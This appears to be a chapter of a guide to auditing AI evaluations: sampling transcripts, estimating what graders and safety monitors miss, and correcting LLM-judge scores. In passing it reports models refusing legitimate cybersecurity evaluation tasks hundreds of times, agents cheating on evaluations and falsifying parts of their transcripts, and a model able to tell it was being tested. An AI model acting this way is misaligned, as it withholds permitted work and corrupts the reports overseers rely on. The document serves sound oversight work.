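In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three small open models solve mathematics problems and then judge their own answers. The researchers compared two ways of finding the wrong answers. The first used the probability the model assigned to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The second used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activity while it judged the answer.

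The researchers considered a case where people could review only 5% of answers. For the model Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, using the probe's ranking to choose those answers would catch 40.2% of the errors, compared with 30.8% using the model's own judgement. Qwen got about 107 of 1,319 problems wrong, so 66 reviews would catch about 43 errors with the probe, 33 with the model's judgement, and five with random selection.

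The following formula gives the error rate among the answers that nobody reviews:

remaining error rate = original error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share reviewed)

For Qwen, the remaining error rate falls from 5.9% with the model's own judgement to 5.1% with the probe. The gain for users is modest, although the reviewers find nearly a third more errors in the same time.

The probe did better in all six combinations of model and dataset, by between 1.3 and 22.5 points, with a median of 7.4. Some of the gains were small because the review could catch only a small share of the errors. Llama 3.1 8B got almost half the problems wrong on MATH, a harder dataset, so reviewing 5% of its answers could catch at most about 10% of its errors. The probe caught 10.1%, close to that maximum, and the model's own judgement caught 8.0%.

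The advantage on Qwen and GSM8K would not have shown up in overall measures of ranking quality such as AUROC, the chance that a ranking places a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The two methods' AUROC scores were statistically indistinguishable. A team that can read only 5% of its outputs should therefore test a ranking at a 5% cutoff.

The method requires access to the model's internals and thousands of correctly labelled answers from the same model and task. Training the probe on one dataset and using it on the other made its ranking worse in all six tests, and the model's own judgement beat it in five. The two datasets also used different numerical precision and answer lengths, so the cause of the decline is unclear. The study did not include large models or agent transcripts.

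The probe also looks for mistakes by the model, while a spot-check of a grader looks for mistakes in the scoring. It might still help readers to concentrate on cases where the probe and the grader disagree, such as answers that the probe rates as probably wrong but the grader passed. Gulati and Wunder did not test this.

#### Ranking by the value of a review

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that the answer most likely to be wrong is not always the best one to review. A reviewer may be unable to correct it, or the error may do little harm. They rank each answer by

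review value = risk × ease of correction × impact / cost of review

Suppose one answer has a 90% risk of overstating the evidence, and another has a 60% risk of containing a wrong number. Park and colleagues give overstatement an ease of 0.09 and an impact of 2, and a wrong number 1 for both. With equal costs, multiplying risk, ease and impact gives review values of 0.16 and 0.60, so the reviewer should check the number first.

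A test of the idea used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. With 144 reviews available, ranking by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%. The minimum possible was 60%, because 144 reviews could cover at most 144 of the 360 wrong answers. But the risk ranking selected about 43 errors that were correctable under the benchmark's rules, while the value ranking selected about 102. As a result, the risk ranking left 88.1% of the wrong answers uncorrected, and the value ranking left 71.6%.

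This result depends heavily on how the researchers set up the test. They chose the scores for ease and impact by hand, created the errors artificially, and used fixed rules instead of human reviewers to decide which errors could be corrected. When they raised the two inputs to the ease score by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. The value ranking also left more error unreviewed when errors were weighted by impact (66.8%, up from 54.9%), and in one test it skipped every overstatement.

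The basic argument is still useful for spot-checks, but "value" should mean how much a transcript helps the checker discover the grader's faults and fix their causes, rather than correct individual answers. The tenth example of a known bug is very likely to be graded wrong, but the checker will learn little from it, so a run with a small chance of revealing a new bug may be worth more. A fault that is hard to correct may also be the most important one to find.

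### A weekly plan for one evaluation suite

Suppose a team tests a customer-service agent on 200 tasks, five times each, every week. Of the 1,000 runs, the grader passes 700 and fails 300. A monitor flags 40 of the passing runs as possible cheating and none of the failures. The team has 12 hours of reader time. At 15 minutes per transcript, it can read 40 transcripts in ten hours and keep two hours for following up. Long agent runs can take much longer to read, and the numbers below should then be smaller.

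| Part of the sample | Transcripts | How the team chooses them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged passes | 10 | At random from 660 | Find undeserved passes and cheating that the monitor missed |
| Failures | 6 | At random from 300 | Find correct work that the grader rejected |
| Flagged passes | 4 | At random from 40 | Check for false alarms |
| Odd tasks | 8 | Two runs from each of four tasks that no model passes or that stronger models fail more often | Find broken tasks and wrong answer keys |
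| Odd runs | 6 | Ungraded runs, extreme lengths, implausible successes | Find harness faults and shortcuts |
| Disputed runs | 3 | Runs on which LLM judges disagree | Find unclear grading rules |
| Main result | 3 | Tasks that decide the comparison the team will report | Check the result that people will use |

The first three rows are the random half. The team should draw these transcripts by script before anyone looks at individual runs, and then choose the directed half. It can mix all 40 transcripts together and hide why each was chosen, so that readers don't expect faults in some and skim the others. Ye and colleagues similarly did not tell their experts whether a question came from the high-accuracy or low-accuracy group.

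Only the random half can support an estimate for all 1,000 runs, and the team must weight it. Each unflagged pass that it reads represents 66 runs, each failure 50 and each flagged pass 10. Suppose readers find wrong grades in three of the four flagged passes, one of the ten unflagged passes and none of the six failures. The estimate is

3 × 10 + 1 × 66 + 0 × 50 = 96 wrong grades, or 9.6% of all runs

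Without the weights, four errors in 20 transcripts would suggest an error rate of 20%. The single error in the unflagged pile accounts for 66 estimated errors, more than twice as many as the three errors in the flagged pile. One transcript is very weak evidence for that many errors, so before relying on the figure, the team should combine random reading from several weeks in which the model, tasks and grader stayed the same.

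When a new model arrives, the team could move the eight transcripts for odd tasks into the random half. Before a release, it could use those eight for the main result instead. With only three hours, the team can still read 12 transcripts: four unflagged passes, two failures and six from the strongest signals. If somebody already reviews the monitor's alerts, the flagged passes are the easiest to drop, since that person will see the false alarms anyway.

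## How many transcripts to read, and what the result proves

The number of transcripts a team must read depends mainly on how common the fault is. Reading five can be enough to find a fault that occurs in half of all runs, but someone who reads 50 will probably miss a fault that occurs in one run out of 143. The calculations below assume random samples.

### The chance of meeting a fault

Suppose a fault affects a share *p* of runs, and a reader who opens an affected transcript recognises the fault with probability *r*. Each random transcript then has a chance *pr* of revealing it. The reader misses it in all *n* transcripts with probability (1 − pr)^n, so

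chance of finding the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − pr)^n

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pr)

| Share of runs with the fault | Readings for a 95% chance, if the reader always recognises it | The same, if the reader recognises it half the time | Chance that 50 readings find it, if the reader always recognises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 11 | Almost 100% |
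| 10% | 29 | 59 | 99% |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 92% |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 39% |
| 0.7% | 427 | 855 | 30% |

Some serious faults are in the top row. On HAL, the grader skipped about half of the Generalist agent's runs. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, describe another fault in a system that analyzes brain scans. An agent counted every statistically significant result as support for a hypothesis, even those that pointed the other way, so nearly all the comparisons seemed to support it when only 12 of 24 did. The automated review missed the error, and a person found it by looking at the code and the outputs. Someone who checked the direction of five random comparisons would very probably have found it too.

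The value of *r* matters as much as *p* and is harder to know. For a fault that leaves no trace in the transcript, such as HAL's double-counted costs, *r* is zero, and reading more transcripts won't reveal it. Readers can also see faults that aren't there. If 5% of runs are faulty, and readers recognise 80% of those but also wrongly object to 2% of the sound runs, they will report a rate of 5.9% (0.8 × 5% + 0.02 × 95%). Reading more transcripts brings the estimate closer to 5.9%, not the true 5%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct for this, but the correction requires a separate set of cases with known answers.

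The formula slightly overstates how many transcripts to read when the sample is a large part of the whole set, because it doesn't account for the fact that nobody reads the same transcript twice. CAISI confirmed seven cheats in about 2,490 runs. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them, the formula gives 1,065 readings, but about 870 would be enough.

### What a clean sample proves

A team that reads *n* transcripts and finds nothing can turn the formula round and ask how common the fault could still be. The highest plausible rate is the one at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time, so (1 − pr)^n = 0.05. When *pr* is small, ln(1 − pr) is close to −pr, and ln(0.05) is close to −3. This gives what statisticians call the rule of three:

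highest plausible rate = 3 / (n × r)

A hundred clean transcripts rule out a rate above 3% if the reader recognises every case, and above 6% if the reader recognises half.

Mohl and colleagues calculated that ruling out a fault rate of 5% takes about 75 transcripts for human readers and 120 for a model scanner. These figures follow from the rule with recognition rates of 80% and 50%, which they chose as cautious assumptions. Their scanners' measured recognition rates ranged from 17% to 93%, and at 17% the requirement rises to about 350 transcripts. To estimate a fault rate rather than rule one out, they suggest about 200 transcripts, which gives a margin of less than 5 percentage points either way if the true rate is below 10%.

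A sample with no errors can easily come from a set that contains some. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of bugs in the software that prepares AI models to run on particular hardware, started from a large collection of bug reports and filtered out those that seemed irrelevant. People then checked three samples of 200 excluded reports. They found no wrongly excluded reports in the first sample, three in the second and one in the third. At the combined rate of 4 in 600, about a quarter of samples of 200 would contain no errors. A team that stopped after the first sample could have concluded that the error rate was probably below 1.5%, but not that the filter made no errors.

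The weekly plan in the previous section includes ten unflagged passing runs. If all ten are clean, the team can rule out only fault rates above about 26% among such runs (the rule of three gives 30%, but it is a little too cautious for samples this small). Ten clean weeks lower that limit to about 3%, provided the model, tasks and grader haven't changed.

### When runs resemble each other

These formulas treat every transcript as a separate piece of evidence. Five runs of one task are not, since a broken tool or a wrong answer key will usually affect all five. The standard correction is

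effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

where *m* is the number of runs read per task and *c* is the correlation between runs of the same task. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if a task's runs are always all faulty or all sound.

Suppose a team reads 100 transcripts, five runs from each of 20 tasks, and *c* is 0.5. The effective sample is 100 / 3, or about 33, so a clean result rules out a rate above 9% instead of 3%. The team could avoid most of this loss, without reading more transcripts, by reading one run from each of 100 tasks. Weekly samples have the same weakness if they keep coming from the same tasks.

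The effect can be large. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 68 long data analyses with 2,225 questions in total. Later questions build on earlier answers, so one early mistake can cause many later ones. The paper therefore calculated margins of error by resampling whole tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 43.5%, with a 95% interval from 36.1% to 50.9%. If the 2,225 answers had been independent, the margin would have been about 2 points instead of 7.4. A margin of 7.4 points is roughly what 170 independent questions would give.

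### Estimating what a monitor misses

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 200. People review all 200 and confirm misbehaviour in 120. They also read 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and find misbehaviour in three.

Three in 300 is 1%, and 1% of the 9,800 unflagged transcripts is 98. The monitor's recall, the share of all misbehaviour that it caught, is then

recall = 120 / (120 + 98) = 55%

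This figure is very uncertain because it depends on three transcripts. The 95% interval for 3 in 300 runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or 20 to 285 missed cases, so recall could be anywhere from 30% to 86%. These numbers also hold only if readers recognise every missed case they read. If they recognise only half, the estimate doubles to 196 missed cases and recall falls to 38%.

A sample with no misses would also have left recall uncertain. By the rule of three, finding no misses in 300 readings is consistent with a miss rate as high as 1%, or 98 missed cases, so the team could claim only that recall was probably at least 55%. To claim at least 90%, it would need to show that the pile held no more than 13 misses, which would take more than 2,000 readings without a miss.

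The difficulty comes from the size of the unflagged pile compared with the number of confirmed cases. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a review of research papers, had a much easier version of the problem. A second reader checked 122 of the 591 papers that remained excluded after screening and restored seven. Weighted for how the sample was drawn, the estimated rate of wrong exclusions was 4.5%, with an interval of 0.7% to 8.4%. That interval is also wide, but it applied to only 469 unread papers, against 1,522 that the review had kept, so the estimated recall was still 98.6%, with an interval of 97.5% to 99.8%.

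Teams that can't read hundreds of transcripts should still report the interval. "Recall is somewhere between 30% and 86%" is a poor result for a safety argument, but it is much more informative than a count of confirmed flags.

### Dividing the reading between flagged and unflagged transcripts

A team that wants the best estimate of the total amount of misbehaviour should read more from groups that are large and from groups where the outcome is hard to predict. The statistician Jerzy Neyman's rule combines the two. Each group's share of the reading should be proportional to

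N × √(p × (1 − p))

where *N* is the size of the group and *p* is the share of it with misbehaviour. For the monitor above, with 500 readings in total:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts (N) | 200 | 9,800 |
| Share with misbehaviour (p) | 60% | 1% |
| √(p × (1 − p)) | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| N × √(p × (1 − p)) | 98 | 975 |
| Readings out of 500 | 46 | 454 |

About 91% of the reading goes to the unflagged pile, although almost everything in it is clean. Most review teams do the opposite. Compared with reading all 200 flagged transcripts and 300 others, this split moderately reduces the standard error of the estimated total, from about 55 cases to 46. Many teams will have to read every flagged transcript anyway, because each one may need a response. Any reading time they have left should go to the unflagged pile.

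Neyman's rule requires a value for *p* in advance, which is what the team is trying to find out. Choi and colleagues solve this with a pilot. Readers check ten items from each group, estimate *p*, and use the estimates to divide up the remaining reading. If none of the ten unflagged transcripts contains misbehaviour, a raw estimate of 0% would leave that group with no further reading. To avoid this, Choi and colleagues add half a case to the count and one to the sample size, which gives 0.5 / 11, or 4.5%. When the reading is finished, the team has to combine the pilot and the later sample with a formula that treats them separately, because the pilot's results determined the size of the later sample.

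Reading in proportion to group size is simpler than Neyman's rule and often does nearly as well. Choi and colleagues simulated 200 human checks of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, after grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. The typical error was 2.46 points with proportional reading and 2.41 with Neyman's rule. Reading equal numbers from each group gave an error of 4.56 points, because it used many of the checks on small groups.

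### Correcting a judge's score

Readers can also use a random audit to correct the score itself. LongDS-Bench relies on an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to compare each answer with a reference. Xu and colleagues gave people 450 answers to grade without showing them the judge's verdicts. The judge had passed half of these and failed the other half. People found that 22 of the 225 passes were wrong and 9 of the 225 failures were right. (The paper's own table of results adds up to 229 passes and 221 failures, which hardly changes the rates.)

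So 90.2% of the judge's passes were right, as were 4.0% of its failures. Rates like these, which start from the verdict and give the chance that the answer is right, are predictive values. If the judge passes a share *q* of all answers, then

corrected score = 0.902 × q + 0.040 × (1 − q)

The five models in the paper averaged 41.0%, which the formula lowers to 39.4%. Correcting for false passes removes 4.0 points, and correcting for false failures adds back 2.4. The audit's size leaves a margin of about 2.2 points either way, so the original 41.0% is still plausible. The correction is also approximate because the audit took equal numbers of answers from six subject areas, while the benchmark has 19 tasks in one area and three in another.

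The audit's own pass rate, 47%, can't be used as an estimate, for the same reason that the weekly plan's results needed weights. Choosing items by the judge's verdict also distorts overall accuracy, so *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) does not report it. This selection method does not distort the share of each verdict that is correct.

#### When to use the Rogan–Gladen formula

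Predictive values change with the model being tested. If a model gets more answers right, a larger share of the judge's passes will be right, even when the judge is no better. The false-pass rate *a* and the false-failure rate *b* start from the truth instead, so they may stay the same when the success rate changes. The first section gave the reported rate as a + (1 − a − b) × p. Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to LLM judges:

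true rate = (reported rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

The LongDS-Bench judge had an *a* of about 6.6% and a *b* of about 6.0%. If a new model gets 80% of the answers right and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge would mark 76.5% as right. Correcting that figure with the old predictive values would give 70.0%, ten points too low, while Rogan–Gladen would give 80%.

The choice therefore depends on where the audit came from. If people audited a sample of the runs whose score the team wants to correct, predictive values are simpler and safer. If the judge's error rates come from another set of answers with a different success rate, the team needs Rogan–Gladen and has to assume that those rates also hold for the new answers. That assumption can fail badly. One checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey became much worse at rejecting wrong answers as models improved.

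The rates *a* and *b* need to be weighted when passes make up a different share of the audit than of the benchmark. In the LongDS-Bench audit, passes made up half of the sample but only 41% of the benchmark, so false passes are over-represented. People judged 238 of the audited answers to be wrong, and the judge had passed 22 of them, so the unweighted *a* is 9.2%, which is too high. Putting the unweighted rates into Rogan–Gladen gives a corrected score of 36.8% instead of 39.4%, an error larger than the correction the formula was meant to make. Weighting each audited pass by 41.0 / 225 and each audited failure by 59.0 / 225 avoids this error.

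*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of research on machine-learning models, reports both raw and weighted results for its own screening rule. The audit sampled 120 of the 1,870 papers that the rule had included and 120 of the 840 that it had excluded. In the raw sample, the rule correctly excluded 70.8% of the ineligible papers and kept 87.2% of the eligible ones. After weighting for the sizes of the two groups, those figures were 52.1% and 93.8%.

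Rogan–Gladen also becomes unstable when the judge is poor. If *a* and *b* are both 30%, the formula divides by 0.4, so an uncertainty of 2 points in the reported rate becomes 5 points in the corrected rate. The formula can also give a negative success rate if the reported rate is lower than *a*. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the method assumes a judge that does better than guessing, and compares the method with an estimator that, like predictive values, starts from the verdict.

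### Combining human and judge scores

Teams often compare a judge with a few human ratings, report good agreement, and then use only the judge's scores. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends a two-stage design that keeps the human ratings in the final result. The judge scores every run, people score a random sample, and the estimate is

judge's average on all runs + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample

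Suppose the judge passes 70% of 1,000 runs. People read a random 100 of them and pass 66, while the judge had passed 72 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate on the sample was 6 points too high, so the estimated pass rate for all 1,000 runs is 70 − 6 = 64%.

Prediction-powered inference is a family of methods based on this calculation, with margins of error that allow for the small human sample. Newer versions also give the judge less weight when it predicts human scores poorly. A biased judge doesn't invalidate the result, since the human sample measures the bias. The sample must be random, and nobody may use it to improve the judge's instructions. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, says that even informally adjusting the judge after looking at the disagreements is like cheating, because it makes the judge look better on those runs than it is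 on the rest.

The benefit depends on the squared correlation between judge and human scores, ρ². With *n* human ratings and *N* judge ratings,

effective number of human ratings = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Suppose the judge in the example wrongly passed eight of the 100 runs and wrongly failed two. Then ρ² is 0.60, and combining the 100 readings with the judge's verdicts gives an estimate about as precise as 217 readings alone would.

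#### How many human ratings the 2026 papers recommend

Kim calculates how many human ratings a team needs to match the precision of 200 ratings by people alone. If ρ² is 0.7, 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge ratings are enough, as are 100 human ratings and 400 judge ratings. Each additional judge rating helps less, and the number of human ratings can't fall below 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60. Adding ratings from a weak judge gains almost nothing. If ρ² is 0.1 and the target is the precision of 100 human ratings, doubling the judge ratings from 200 to 400 saves three human ratings.

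Teams can read slightly fewer transcripts overall by reading a larger share of those where the judge is worse. In one of Kim's examples, the judge rates 500 items of a type where it predicts human ratings well (ρ² of 0.8) and 500 of a type where it predicts them badly (0.3). The best plan needs 33 human ratings of the first type and 61 of the second, 94 in total. By the same formula, reading both types at the same rate would need about 101, so a team without good estimates of ρ² can do that with little extra reading.

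Arawjo ran simulations with small samples and recommends at least 30 human ratings for each model or condition, and never fewer than 15. The judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, where the effect is like making the human sample about one and a half times as large. Below 0.2, the team might as well use the human ratings alone. With 30 human and 300 judge ratings, a ρ² of 0.4 adds the equivalent of only about 17 human ratings.

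Choi and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result. They had eight models judge one another's answers, then compared using human ratings to measure a judge's error rates for a Rogan–Gladen-type formula with using them to estimate the model's accuracy directly. Using the judge required fewer human ratings in only 6 of 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The comparison was biased in the judges' favor because it left out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to test them on.

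This does not contradict the other two papers. Choi and colleagues' method uses human ratings only to estimate the judge's error rates and then relies on the judge's scores, so any uncertainty about those error rates carries over into the result. In a two-stage design, the human ratings already provide a usable estimate, and adding the judge's scores can only improve it, apart from a small loss when there are too few ratings to weight the judge properly. A team with 100 human ratings should therefore usually use them in a two-stage estimate.

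### Why high agreement can hide a serious fault

When most transcripts are clean, a monitor can agree with people almost all the time and still miss much of what it should catch. The monitor in the earlier example raised 80 false alarms and missed an estimated 98 cases in 10,000 transcripts, so it agreed with people 98.2% of the time, but its recall was only 55%. A monitor that never flagged anything would have agreed 97.8% of the time. Mohl and colleagues found the same pattern in a real scanner, where GPT-5.4 matched the human labels for unclear answer formats 93% of the time but caught only a quarter of the faults.

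A judge that passes nearly everything also looks accurate when the model it grades is good. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be 80.5% accurate. In Choi and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when it judged GPT-5.5. Estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy with this judge would have taken about four times as many human ratings as estimating it without the judge.

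Agreement can also vary between parts of a test. Kim cites a study of empathy in conversations, in which agreement between experts and LLM judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. An average would hide the aspects that the judges could hardly assess.

A small bias does the most harm when it favours one side of a comparison. Arawjo demonstrates this with 860 real student essays on four topics. Six LLM judges scored the essays, and their average score had an agreement of 0.66 with human raters, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". The judges' scores showed a highly significant difference between two of the topics (p = 0.0003), but trained raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference between them (p = 0.47). The judges had been slightly generous to one topic and slightly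 harsh to another, and with so many essays this was enough to produce a statistically significant result. Prediction-powered inference with 30 human ratings per topic removed the apparent difference.

Higher agreement doesn't reliably protect against this. In Arawjo's simulations of scores on a rating scale, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers call "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge produces less random noise, so a small bias can pass the test for significance. With pass-or-fail scores, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but one simulated judge with an agreement of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time.

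The LongDS-Bench judge agreed with human graders on 93.1% of the audited answers. Xu and colleagues report agreement for each grader, from 92.0% to 94.7%, but not for each model that wrote the answers. The audit included 90 answers from each of five models. If all 22 false passes had come from one model, about half of that model's audited passes would have been wrong, and the overall agreement would still have been 93.1%. Anyone who uses the judge to rank the models needs the judge's error rates for each model.

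## How to read a transcript, record the finding and act on it

The sample sizes in the previous section depend on *r*, the chance that a reader who opens a faulty transcript recognises the fault. A good procedure raises *r* and leaves a record that other people can check.

A 2025 study by UK AISI, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, used many of the steps below. The researchers ran nine models ten times each on 71 private cybersecurity tasks, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words. In each task, an agent had to find a hidden flag and enter it with a "submit" tool. The models came from two unnamed developers and were labelled A1 to A4 and B1 to B5. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once, and the researchers wanted to know whether such figures reflected what the models could really do.

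### Assemble what the reader needs

A reader needs the agent's full instructions, the intended solution, the raw log, and the grader's input and verdict.

The instructions can take some work to collect. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each add part of the agent's input. Tool results can add more. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", so the model could detect that it was being tested. The task description alone would not have revealed this, and researchers discovered it only later, according to Dubois and colleagues.

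Knowing the intended solution helps a reader recognise shortcuts. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that reviewer models often mistook legitimate solutions to hacking challenges for cheating, and became much more reliable once they had the official write-ups. People who didn't write the task probably have the same difficulty. A write-up can't replace expertise, though, because a reader who only compares the run with the write-up will reject a valid method that the task's author didn't think of. A reader who can't judge a run should record that and pass the run to an expert instead of deferring to the grade.

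A sound grader can reach a wrong verdict if its input is incomplete. *RubricCraft* (2026), a paper on grading criteria, treats the input an LLM judge receives as a separate source of error, alongside the judge itself and its criteria.

The log can also be wrong. HAL's saved lists of agent actions included the grader's actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case in which agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse it. For an important finding, the reader should compare the log with a record the agent can't edit, such as network traffic or the final state of a database.

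### Judge the run before seeing its grade

The reader should read the task, then the transcript, and write down a verdict before looking at the grade. Someone who already knows that a run failed tends to look for the agent's mistake and may not consider that the grader made one.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, gave two readers the questions, the correct answers, the agents' answers and the events in order. Neither reader saw the automatic scorer's labels, the models' names or the other reader's decisions. *Counsel* (2026), a collection of human judgements about LLM judges, displayed the judge's output beside the transcript. Showing the output suits a study of whether a judge's flags are right, but it probably makes readers less likely to notice errors the judge missed.

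Hiding the grade is harder than it seems. Kirgis and colleagues say they withheld the result from the LLM judges in their tau-bench audit, but the first question in their published rubric is whether the run failed. The remaining questions are in an order that would also work for people. They cover whether the agent obeyed the airline's written policy, then whether it did what the customer wanted, and only then whether the reference answer is at fault.

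Reading a transcript took 10 to 40 minutes in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception between agents. In *Counsel*, it took about 20 minutes for a tau-bench run and 30 for a coding run. For larger collections, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some transcripts in full and, for others, reading only the start and end or about five turns on either side of a suspicious moment. Someone who reads only the start and end will catch an agent that refused or gave up, but can miss a shortcut in the middle. The record should state how much of the transcript the person read.

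Transcripts often contain little reasoning. In the study of 6,390 transcripts, more than three quarters of B5's commentary messages were empty, and models A3 and A4 hardly used their reasoning mode although the researchers had set it to high. When there is reasoning, it may leave out the important part, as UK AISI found with models that cheated. Readers should therefore record what the agent did as an observation and why it did it as a guess.

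### Write down the fault, its place and its likely cause

A run may go wrong long before it visibly fails. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer applications, readers marked the step that caused the failure, the type of error, and the step at which the agent first recognised the failure. They had to cite the steps that supported each label. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of hallucinations in industrial workflows, also had readers record the type and exact location of each error. They could not label a failure as a hallucination without clear evidence that the agent had made something up.

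A record for run 3 in the invented refund example from the first section might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run, and how much the reader read | Refund task, run 3; all of it |
| Verdict before seeing the grade | Pass |
| Stored grade | 0 |
| Fault | The grader never ran |
| Place | Message 14: the correct refund goes through. Message 16: the agent says goodbye and leaves the ticket open. No grader entry follows |
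| Likely cause | The harness calls the grader only when the ticket closes |
| Next check | Count all runs that have a score but no grader entry |

Transcripts with no fault need a record too. Without one, nobody can later tell whether a reader checked for a problem and found none or never checked. UK AISI's researchers say their own study should have had a tighter protocol that recorded whether each feature was present or absent, how many transcripts contained it and how often it occurred in each one. They also had no sampling procedure that would let them put statistical limits on how common a feature was.

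The protocol also did not define an "issue". The researchers suggest defining it either as anything that affects what the results show about a model's capability, or as a failure that would disappear with slightly more effort to get the best out of the model. The first definition is better for spot-checking a grader because the second leaves out undeserved passes.

The list of fault types should be short. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three models labelled the same 523 pieces of transcript, giving each a broad action and a finer sub-action. All three chose the same pair of labels for only 330 pieces, or 63%, and they agreed more on the broad actions than on the sub-actions. People may do better, but a few broad types, an "other" category and a sentence describing the fault will usually be more useful than a long list.

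### Have a second person read disputed cases

If the reader disagrees with the grade or is unsure, a second person should read the transcript without knowing the first reader's verdict. The second person should also read some undisputed runs, since the first reader and the grader may have made the same mistake. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, second readers independently labelled 30% of the runs by three of the agents, and a third reader settled disagreements.

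Readers tend to agree more about whether an agent succeeded than about what its behaviour means.

| Source | What people judged | How often two readers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Whether the whole task was complete | 89% to 99%, depending on the agent |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) | Whether a phone-operating agent succeeded | 88% |
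| *AURA-Eval* (2026) | Whether an agent noticed a risk and acted safely | 77% |
| *Inter-Agent Influence* | Persuasion, deception and related behaviour | 73% |

These percentages come from different tasks and kinds of label, so small differences between them mean little. But they do show that one person's judgment about something like deception is weak evidence.

Disagreements can also show that the question is at fault. *Inter-Agent Influence* reviewed 48 cases in which people had disagreed with the automatic scorer. One question asked whether an agent had offered to change its proposal. The scorer counted an offer made at any point in the conversation, as the question literally asked, but readers independently chose not to count offers made after the other agent had rejected the proposal. Adding more readers would not have resolved this, because the readers and the scorer were answering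 different questions. After human labelling exposed four scenarios with no clear request from the user, *AURA-Eval* removed those and similar ones from its benchmark.

Some teams settle disputes by discussion, and others give them to a new reader who doesn't know the earlier verdicts. Discussion quickly exposes misread evidence, but a confident colleague may win the argument for the wrong reasons. Either way, the team should keep the original verdicts and publish the original rate of agreement, because the settled labels will look more certain than they were. If careful readers still disagree, the team can legitimately record the result as "unclear".

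### Expect the criteria to change

People often work out what they consider a fault as they read. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine professionals use a tool that creates automatic checks from human grades. The task was to grade a model's lists of the people, companies and other entities named in 100 tweets.

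Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept lists in which most entries were proper nouns. One participant marked outputs as bad without believing they were, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Several realised they needed to go back and change grades.

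Nine people doing one task can't show how common this is, but later work has built on the idea. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a scoring tool that develops its criteria from the outputs instead of requiring users to state them all in advance.

Changing criteria can distort a spot-check. If a reader finds two faults in the first 20 transcripts and six in the next 20, the grader may have got worse, or the reader may have become stricter. A team can avoid this by settling the criteria on an initial batch, writing them down, and then judging every transcript in the sample by them. One participant in the 2024 study thought everyone should look at 20 examples first. If the criteria change later, someone must re-read the earlier transcripts.

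A changed criterion isn't always a better one. The two participants who relaxed the rule about proper nouns did so after seeing how often the model broke it. That may have been sensible for their purpose, but the same reasoning could lead an evaluator to excuse any common fault. Each change should therefore have a written reason other than how many outputs fail.

### Search all transcripts for the same pattern

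One faulty transcript shows that a problem exists, but not how common it is. UK AISI's researchers first read a selection of failed runs from ten tasks. They saw B4 and B5 refuse the work, while A1, B2 and B3 tried and then stopped engaging. The researchers then ran simple counts on the full set.

About 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", usually entered through the submit tool. B4 used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The researchers concluded that B4 had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so they couldn't tell whether it could solve those tasks. Mohl and colleagues cite this audit. A text search also found a standard refusal in 10% of B5's transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31%.

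A chart of transcript lengths would have shown the odd cluster at 800 messages even if nobody had read a transcript first. Reading was still useful, because the researchers learned what to look for and which phrases to search for.

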